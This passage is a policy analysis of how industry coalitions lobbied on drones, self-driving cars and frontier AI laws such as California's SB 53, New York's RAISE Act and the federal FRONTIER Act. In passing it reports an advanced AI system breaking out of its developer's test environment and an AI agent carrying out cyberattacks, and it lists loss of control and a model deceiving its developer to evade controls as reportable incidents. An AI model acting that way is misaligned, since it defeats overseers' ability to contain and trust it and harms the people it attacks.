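Whether China leads in self-driving cars depends on the measure. The Chamber's list of Chinese leads relies on an October 2024 article that was 15 months old when the Chamber cited it. Farrah gave the Senate newer figures, saying that Baidu ran about 1,700 vehicles and Pony.ai provided 26,000 trips a week. Baidu and Waymo each reported reaching about 250,000 rides a week during 2025, with Waymo getting there about six months earlier. Chinese companies have moved faster into other countries, and WeRide has permits in five. China's robotaxi market is still small. Farrah cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that it was worth $54 million in 2025,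 though it could reach $47 billion by 2035.

Chinese companies make more humanoid robots than American companies do. AgiBot has built its 5,000th, and UBTech planned to make 5,000 in 2026. According to DroneXL, Chinese investment in robotics reached about $7.9 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2024.

China's safety rules are mostly no looser than American ones. Its industry ministry approves car models before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own. In April 2025, after three students died in a Xiaomi car crash, the ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving" and to get approval before changing it by remote update. NHTSA doesn't require approval for such updates. Chinese guidelines from 2023 call for at least one remote operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Companies also need test licences and may use only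 approved roads. An article Farrah cites is headlined "China's self-driving car push hits legal and cost roadblocks". Since 2024, China has also required owners to register even drones under 250 grams, which American hobbyists can fly unregistered.

Officials in China can also waive obstacles for companies they favour, and companies there face less risk from lawsuits and critical press coverage. So Chinese companies may find it easier to operate even under stricter written rules. But an association that wants to copy this advantage would need to ask for public money and official support, not fewer safety requirements. Farrah told the Senate that the United States should not emulate Chinese policy.

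Drones are the best test of the claim that slow rulemaking lets Chinese companies take markets, and the evidence is mixed. DJI won the consumer market while Congress barred the FAA from making rules for hobby drones. The American company 3D Robotics stopped making consumer drones in 2016 because it could not match DJI's prices, and faster rules would not have helped it. Delivery drones fit the claim better. Zipline, a California company, began delivering blood in Rwanda in 2016, years before the FAA allowed similar flights in the United States. American patients went without the service during the delay, but Zipline remained an American company and later used its experience at home.

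## What industry coalitions have asked for in frontier AI regulation

Technology associations also cite competition with China when they lobby on frontier AI. Since 2025 they have mainly asked for a federal rule that overrides state laws, as the self-driving associations did. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted one. California and New York have laws on the safety of frontier models, and the Illinois legislature passed one in May 2026.

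### Who speaks for the companies

General technology associations do most of the routine lobbying. They include TechNet, a network of technology executives, and the Chamber of Progress. The Chamber of Progress's members include Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce are also active. Most of these groups' members use AI or sell products that contain it, and only a few build frontier models.

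The Frontier Model Forum is much narrower. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It mostly publishes technical guidance on testing and securing models. That guidance could gain legal weight, because California's law requires large developers to explain how they use industry best practices. The Forum's position is a little like A3's in robotics (see the section on the robot standard), although no regulator has adopted the Forum's guidance as a reference.

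Since August 2025 investors and executives have also spent heavily on elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it launched with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors.

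A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it goes to elections. People at two of the Forum's four founding companies were therefore funding opposite sides, although Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's.

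### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who did not comply. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. They argued that Congress should set such rules and that the bill would drive developers out of the state. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it on behalf of startups and of open models, which anyone can download and modify.

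Anthropic instead asked for specific changes to the bill. Its July 2024 letter proposed dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and relying on lawsuits after harm, with much less enforcement beforehand. In August Wiener, the bill's author, removed the agency, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and took out criminal penalties for false statements to the state. He said he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, but not all. This is the best evidence of influence in the AI record, because the request came first, the new text matched it and Wiener confirmed the connection. But the request came from one company, while the associations wanted no bill and kept opposing it after the changes.

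Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how they were used. Industry groups and some academics had made much the same argument. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, while more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had urged Newsom to sign it. The veto gave the associations what they asked for, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to it.

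Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their 2025 report favoured public disclosure, incident reporting and outside assessment, and Wiener drew on it for a lighter bill, SB 53. The July 2025 version still required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final version did not. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association lobbied against SB 53, while Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it a year after his veto.

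It isn't clear who got the audits removed. The academics had favoured outside assessment, so the pressure probably came from companies, or from legislators who wanted to be sure the governor would sign. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined the European Union's code of practice or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law lets California accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, which is a small part of what OpenAI wanted.

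Much of what SB 53 requires was already common among the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all voluntarily published safety frameworks by mid-2024. The law therefore required fairly little new work from them, and it also applied to competitors that had published less.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, in June 2025. Technology associations and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, again mostly because they did not want different rules in different states. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it with the text of California's law, then signed it in December after legislators agreed to a compromise.

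| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Models costing over $100 million to train | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training | Revenue above $500 million |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
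| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Every change to the RAISE Act in the table made it easier on developers, and only the reporting deadline stayed the same. This is consistent with industry influence, as the companies' request came before the changes. But Hochul may also have been following California, which had already enacted a text that leading developers accepted. Copying another state's law is the easiest way to answer a complaint about conflicting state laws. After she signed, OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the law but repeated that they would prefer a federal one.

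The complaint about small firms is weak against these laws. The most extensive duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. The complaint is stronger against other state AI laws, such as those covering the use of software in hiring or lending, because those can reach any business. The associations next campaigned against both kinds of law.

### The moratorium

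In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. A scholar at the R Street Institute had proposed a moratorium in 2024, and in March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures. OpenAI's request does not closely match the House text, because OpenAI offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government in exchange for relief, while the House asked companies for nothing.

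Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reports that most companies largely deferred to groups such as the Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, which represents internet and telecommunications firms. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects eleven statements backing the provision to override state laws. Five complain of a "patchwork" of state laws, six appeal to American leadership or competitiveness, and four mention the cost to startups or small businesses. Only one names China, although the committee wrote in its introduction that the provision would help to beat China. The committee chose the statements, so they probably overstate how much the supporters agreed. Even so, the National Retail Federation conceded that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating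 AI".

Opponents of the House text came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general objected to it. So did a group that included the consumer organisation Public Citizen and unions or activist groups of workers at Google's parent company and Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations*. The main objection, which appears in New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, was that states would have to stop regulating even though no federal standard existed. Opponents of the self-driving bills had said the same about vehicle software (see the section on federal preemption).

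Supporters in the Senate softened the provision by tying it to $500 million in optional AI funding, stating that general consumer protection laws would still apply, and finally offering to cut its length from ten years to five. The deal collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, since even the provision's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it could not pass.

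Some companies had also broken with the associations. Amodei argued in The New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year ban was far too blunt. In September Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act, under which AI companies could apply to be excused from federal rules, much as drone companies had under Section 333 (see the section on aviation law). The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* has 25 names, including TechNet, NetChoice, the Chamber of Commerce, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

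### The executive order and the states' response

An attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill failed in December 2025. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from the money left over in a federal broadband programme after the networks are built.

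OpenAI, Meta and Google had been pressing the White House and Congress since the summer, according to Bloomberg Government. But the administration had its own reasons to act. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser and a technology investor, publicly favoured preemption. The companies' requests came early enough to have influenced the order, but officials might well have issued it without them.

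The executive order also gave the industry less than a statute would have, because it cannot repeal a state law and the task force has to persuade a court. EPIC, the privacy group that obtained the documents on drone lobbying, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

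States kept legislating. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont in May to veto it, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 would make large frontier developers undergo independent audits, a requirement that California had dropped the year before.

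CCIA's main evidence for preemption is its chief economist's estimate that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. Only a handful of the 131 concern frontier models. A company that sells AI products in fifty states can reasonably cite the total, but it has little bearing on whether California should require a safety framework from OpenAI.

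### The federal bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers, CCIA's president, welcomed its emphasis on American leadership. But members of Congress who are willing to override state laws usually want something in return, which makes things difficult for the associations. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's rival plan of December 2025 also promised one rulebook, but *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the industry's preferred approach "AI amnesty". A draft that Roll Call (2026) described in March would have denied fair-use protection to works that AI derives from copyrighted ones, and required public companies to report AI layoffs every quarter.

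In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Most of its safety duties came from state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections all closely track laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft also adds licensed independent assessors and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

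Both industry and its critics disliked the draft. NetChoice said its "aggressive auditing regime" endangered trade secrets. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called it a giveaway to the industry, and the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large companies, said it would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which collects these reactions, reported that Illinois's law would survive the draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's view that it would not is more convincing, since a law on how developers manage the risks of frontier models is the clearest example of what the draft barred.

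Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The July column follows Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Duties on disclosure of catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports |
| Time limit | Three years | None mentioned |
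| Continuing independent assessment | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Yearly compliance audit | Part of the assessment | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |

The most demanding duty now applied to far fewer companies, which partly answers NetChoice. The sponsors gave other reasons. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the thresholds spare smaller innovators, and another co-sponsor, Scott Peters, credits researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill. The preemption clause covered a narrower subject but no longer expired. It bars "new substantive obligations", so a state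 could argue that a law already in force is not new, although the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

The bill is stricter than the self-driving bill of 2026, which left the company to judge its own safety case. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed assessor with access to unredacted records. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model for 90 days at a time. But the developer would choose the assessor, and the bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) makes assessors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless assessor would risk little more than losing their licence.

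TechNet responded politely to the June draft without endorsing it. It called the draft "a constructive starting point", welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" and said it hoped to keep working with the sponsors. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill.

Two incidents increased pressure on Congress that summer. In the week the bill appeared, an advanced system broke out of its developer's test environment, according to co-sponsor Erin Houchin. In September, ten members from both parties cited cyberattacks by an OpenAI agent on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and asked House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). The June draft came before both incidents, so neither can explain it.

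Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had voiced concerns about the talks a few days earlier, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Neither chamber has passed its bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced.

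### Election money and the November rewrite

Leading the Future targeted Bores, who was running for Congress in New York, as a warning to other politicians. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second. This is poor evidence that the money worked, because the side that spent nearly twice as much lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The Illinois legislature still passed SB 315 during the campaign against Bores.

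The networks pulled back after the primaries. Sledge, using federal records and independent race ratings, found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Over the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. In their biggest contested general election race, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

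Win rates make such committees look stronger than they are. The spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that served as a model for the AI networks, claimed 86 wins in 93 races, but it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Opposition to data centres also hurt the AI groups, which had to defend an unpopular industry in a year when voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

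Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that turns the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive. The Tech Oversight Project had asked for something close to this in June, but the election is the more likely cause, since the bill's Democratic sponsor no longer needed to concede as much. On 1 December, Schruers was still arguing for a single national rule, on a panel with a Utah legislator and EPIC's Alan Butler (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

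### What filings and studies add

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 648 organisations that reported federal lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI's reported lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Leading the Future later spent more than four times OpenAI's 2024 total against Bores alone. Lobbyists name the subject and often the bill in their federal filings, but they do not have to disclose what they wanted, so the filings cannot meet the first condition for showing influence.

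Research on AI lobbying is thin. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences AI rules. Fifteen described agenda-setting, where companies affect which problems officials think about, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information that regulators need. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none. The interviews show what experts believe happens, but not how often industry influence changes the text of a rule. The study of comments on federal AI dockets described in the first section measures what commenters submitted, but not whether they got what they wanted.

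Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides, some of whom worked for members leading on AI legislation, took an industry-funded trip to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The companies were lobbying for preemption at the time. No one has linked the trip to a specific clause in legislation, and the main House bill has since moved away from what the companies wanted.

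## Which of these patterns should be expected in frontier AI

The drone, vehicle and robot cases suggest six things to expect from industry coalitions in frontier AI. For each, the table gives the condition under which it should hold, a sign that would refute it, and a score based on events from 2024 to early December 2026. Most of those events happened before the expectations were formed, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

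| Expectation | Condition | What would refute it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations will offer a light federal duty in return for preemption | States have binding laws or are close to passing them | Associations seek preemption and offer no duty, or accept a law that lets stricter state rules survive | Mixed |
| They will seek to write the technical standards that the law then cites | The law relies on outside practice because the agency has no standard of its own | The agency writes its own tests, and companies don't contest this | Too early to say |
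| They will support reporting duties and later ask for higher thresholds | Companies have reported for long enough to know the cost | Associations leave the thresholds alone for several years | Too early to say |
| Large and small firms will split over rules that only large firms can meet | The rule covers both | Both lobby for the same text | Mixed |
| Companies will use the argument about China to exclude rivals as well as to loosen rules | Chinese products compete with theirs | They cite China only when they want lighter rules | Confirmed, mainly for individual companies |
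| A serious accident will delay bills more than it changes them | The bill gives the industry something it wants | Bills move faster after an accident, or gain new duties because of it | Too early to say |

### How the six have fared

In AI, associations have been more willing to ask for preemption than to offer anything in return. The 2025 moratorium would have required nothing of companies. Americans for Prosperity's January 2026 coalition letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, asked Congress to displace certain state AI laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed". The self-driving associations, by contrast, offered the safety duty when they asked for preemption.

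The sponsors of the June 2026 draft took most of its federal duty for AI from state laws. TechNet hoped the draft would help avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". In July, after the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, TechNet did not mention state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic come closer to the expected bargain, since both supported New York's law while asking for a federal one. The November rewrite, which would let stricter state laws survive, should be a better test. Broadband Breakfast lists whether CCIA would accept such a floor among the open questions for the new Congress.

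Nobody yet knows who will write the technical standards for frontier AI, but the FRONTIER Act would leave companies plenty of room to influence them. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks that incorporate widely accepted national, international and industry practices. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for those frameworks. Because the office would be new, it would probably start from existing documents, many of them written by the developers or their Frontier Model Forum. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that the leading firms' practices will become the benchmark for everyone else. Outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test so general that their judgments would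 depend heavily on the detailed guidance.

The pattern on reporting comes from AVIA, which called for a crash database and within months wanted to exclude minor crashes from it. California has required AI developers to report incidents only since January 2026, so they have had little time to ask for similar changes. But the FRONTIER Act would already allow for such a request, because it would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for coverage by rule, while the summary mentions no power to lower them.

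The split between large and small firms is less clear in AI than it was in cars, where General Motors tried to keep Google out. One reason is that the state laws exempt most startups from their most extensive requirements. Andreessen Horowitz still opposed those laws, and it backed the SANDBOX Act alongside Meta, Microsoft and Dell, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The sharper disagreement has been among the large developers, with Anthropic on one side and OpenAI and Meta usually on the other. A split between large and small firms could still emerge, because the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of a company with only $50 million in revenue if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years, which could include a well-funded startup.

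The China argument is the clearest match. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* promotes the SANDBOX Act as part of a plan to win the race with China. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI used the argument to ask for relief from state laws. It also called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-controlled" and recommended that the government consider banning Chinese-made models. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. The security reasons may well be sincere, but both the ban and the chip limits would hold back competitors. Trade associations have mostly kept to asking for lighter rules, perhaps because many of their members buy AI models and would lose a cheap supplier under a ban, as police forces did with Chinese drones.

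The evidence on accidents so far leans against the expectation. Congress stalled its self-driving legislation after the Uber crash in 2018, as Automotive Fleet reported at the time. In 2026, however, supporters of the FRONTIER Act cited AI incidents as a reason to hurry. Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now said that they made strong rules "even more imperative", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, a site that collects press releases from Congress. The difference is probably that the 2017 self-driving bills would have freed companies from rules, so a crash helped their opponents, while the FRONTIER Act would mostly add duties, so an incident helps its supporters. The White House had also begun to act before the summer's incidents. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that President Trump signed an order signalling more oversight of the most powerful models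 in the same week that the June draft appeared. But the bill has not left committee, so the incidents have not yet produced a law.

### What frontier AI lacks

Drone companies already had a regulator, the FAA, and could not fly beyond their operators' sight without its permission, so they had to ask for rules. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that even a test flight of a new aircraft design needs a special FAA certificate. Developers need no comparable licence to train a frontier model or use it internally. An association that dislikes an AI bill can therefore prefer no bill at all, which may explain why the associations have offered so little in return for preemption. In this respect AI is closer to self-driving cars, which companies could already put on the road if the vehicles met existing standards.

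Without an agency, there is also nobody to charter a committee to write the first draft, which is how outsiders got their earliest say over the drone rules. Lobbying moves instead to legislatures and governors, where it is more likely to meet opposition. This would probably reverse once an agency existed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how the FAA handles AI and found that a shortage of expert staff and a lack of good methods for testing AI systems could hold federal agencies back. A new office would have even fewer experts and weaker testing methods, and the people best able to help would work for the developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the AI industry as a whole is prone to capture because of its fast innovation, information gap and concentrated resources.

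*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that so few firms build frontier systems that regulators can monitor them without a huge increase in staff. This concentration also makes trade associations less important, since each developer can afford its own lobbyists. The best-documented influence on an AI bill came from Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, so forecasts about associations may fit individual companies better.

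**A safety baseline.** A robotaxi company can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Frontier AI has no such comparison for the harms that worry legislators most. The FRONTIER Act would define a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95% confident that a model had less than a 1% chance of causing such an incident in a year. If none had happened yet, the rule of thumb for trucks would apply here too:

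3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 years of use without a catastrophe

Twenty models in service at once would need 15 years, and their developers would replace all of them long before then. Even an annual risk of 1% per model would not be reassuring, because twenty models at that rate would cause about one catastrophe every five years.

Without a baseline, companies can point to the lack of data showing harm, and critics to the lack of data showing safety. Legislators then tend to require processes, such as frameworks and audits. This gives more power to whoever defines good process, which strengthens the expectation about standards.

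*The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) proposed that NHTSA update its standards after each self-driving crash, using the industry's own data and simulations. This could work for cars because there are many crashes and most are small. A regulator could not sensibly wait for a series of AI catastrophes, so it has to learn from near misses. The FRONTIER Act's list of reportable incidents therefore includes outsiders gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

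*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) offers aviation's compulsory reporting of safety occurrences as a model for AI, but calls the analogy imperfect. AI capabilities change quickly, and people disagree more about what to measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. A count of near misses would also be easier to dispute than a count of crashes, because a company that looked harder would find more near misses, just as carmakers whose vehicles transmit data report more crashes. Definitions and thresholds should therefore be at least as contested in AI as they were in cars.

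The frontier AI industry has organised opponents. In May 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups told Trahan, in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), that they had worked for a year to block preemption and were "deeply troubled" by her talks with Obernolte. Unions, state attorneys general and a well-funded election network have also resisted the industry.

However, few of these opponents know AI as well as pilots know flying. ALPA could attach an experiment to its dissent, and helicopter operators knew how many flights they made near the ground. Outsiders can learn much less about an unreleased model. They do cite science, though. Tran and colleagues found that university commenters on federal AI dockets cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses whose comments were as long. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed at the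 time, compared with 39% for universities. But the most relevant facts are often in the developer's own records. Companies are therefore likely to have the most influence over technical detail and the least over preemption, which any governor or union can understand and oppose.

### Companies that ask for regulation

One objection to the whole comparison is that leading AI companies have asked for regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, and Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53.

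The older industries asked for regulation too. AUVSI spent more than a decade pressing for drone rules, AVIA wants a compulsory safety case, and A3 publishes the robot standard itself. AI companies might differ in that they ask for rules even though they can already release their products without them.

Sceptics reply that the companies ask for rules they already meet, as the leading developers mostly already met the requirements of SB 53. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises companies that instead ask for regulatory relief in return for voluntary cooperation, citing the rivalry with China.

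Anthropic's record fits both readings. Its requests on SB 1047 suited its own interests, but it has also given millions of dollars to the side that wants tighter rules, which would be an expensive way just to look responsible. However, a company that markets itself on safety also benefits when rules force its rivals to match its safety practices.

Nobody outside the companies can be certain of their motives, and rule-makers mostly do not need to be. They can ask whether a company supports provisions that could harm its own interests. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which could take a developer's own model out of use, are a much harder test of this than a requirement to publish a document.

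### Published comparisons with aviation and cars

Two comparisons of AI with self-driving cars reach opposite conclusions. In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that the failure of the 2017 bills was a harmful mistake. They cite more than 278,000 traffic deaths between 2018 and 2024 and say opponents ignored the lives that faster adoption would have saved. They want Congress to stop states from regulating the training, evaluation and launch of leading AI models.

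Frazier and Thierer's claim about deaths is weak. If three makers had each sold every exempt vehicle that the 2017 House bill allowed in its first three years, the total would have been 525,000, or fewer than one in 500 of the roughly 280 million vehicles on American roads. Companies could already deploy ordinary car models with driving software, and Arizona and Texas allowed those cars to run empty, so the technology seems to have limited deployment more than the law did. Frazier and Thierer also say there was clear evidence that the cars were safer, but the best such evidence dates from 2025 and covers one company. Their argument that delay does harm that nobody counts is stronger. Their case for a national rule on training is also fairly strong, because a developer can't train a separate model for each state, just as a carmaker can't design fifty cars.

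Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, draws the other lesson in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argues that companies should not police themselves, that agencies should not defer to industry for solutions, and that regulators have too few people who understand the technology. Her examples are good evidence that AI fails in ways its makers do not predict. A Cruise car, for instance, hit a bus because its software treated the bus as normal length and rejected sensor data that showed otherwise. Her count of at least 25 deaths is less useful here, because it includes deaths involving driver-assistance systems that a human was supposed to supervise. She also wrote that a language model might give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you, but that contrast is weaker now that AI agents can carry out cyberattacks.

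Neither article addresses the biggest difference between a car and a frontier model, which is that a driving system has one job and its maker can state the conditions it is designed for. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) warns that policymakers designed many of their tools for AI with a single task, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for general-purpose systems. A safety case is harder to write when nobody can list everything the product will do.

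Aviation is the more popular comparison. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) recommended aviation's tight rules and safety culture for AI, and Mukunda's *How to Regulate AI?* (2025) argued for regulating AI like airlines. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses aviation to argue that strict regulation and progress can go together, since flying became much safer as the rules tightened. Engines, radar and weather forecasting also improved over those decades, so the rules don't explain all of the gain in safety.

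*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that draws on nuclear power and other high-risk industries, finds that scholars of domestic safety rules are generally hopeful about such borrowing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), for example, base a proposal for safety documentation partly on liability rules for aviation software. *AI Behind Closed Doors* is more cautious. It puts aviation in an appendix and compares AI mainly with dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, because their effects can spread quickly and are hard to undo, while an accident in flight testing usually stays local.

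Most of these writers have airliners in mind, a mature product that the FAA has regulated since 1958. Drones are a better guide to how the agency treats something new. For drones, the FAA relied on committees with many industry members, took years longer than Congress had ordered, and kept a weight limit that a task force had worked out in a few days.

### Design choices for rule-makers

The evidence for the following choices comes mostly from single cases, so it is suggestive at best.

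**Committees on AI standards should be balanced, especially in their chairs.** Manned aviation and civil liberties groups gained little from their seats on the FAA's BVLOS committee, and by AOPA's account the chairs decided the final text. A rule-maker setting up an AI committee could appoint two chairs with opposing interests and publish the working groups' drafts. It could also put the concerns of outside groups, such as privacy, in the charter so that their seats give them some influence.

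AI standards bodies should publish votes and dissents. Dissents would show outsiders what technical choices were contested, which is hard to discover when most of the experts work for a few companies. Because the FAA released the BVLOS ballots and letters of dissent, outsiders could see that there was serious disagreement about right of way despite the large majority. The FAA later reopened public comment on that question. The letters may not have caused this, but they were easy to publish.

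**Rules should set a review date and say what happens if it is missed.** Technical limits can outlast the reasons for them. The 250-gram threshold for drones has been in place since 2015. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* reports that American standards written for glass mirrors kept out a camera-based replacement that had been on sale in Europe since 2016. The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns against basing heavy regulation on technical assumptions that may change. Developers may find ways to make equally capable models with less computation, so a review should be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it.

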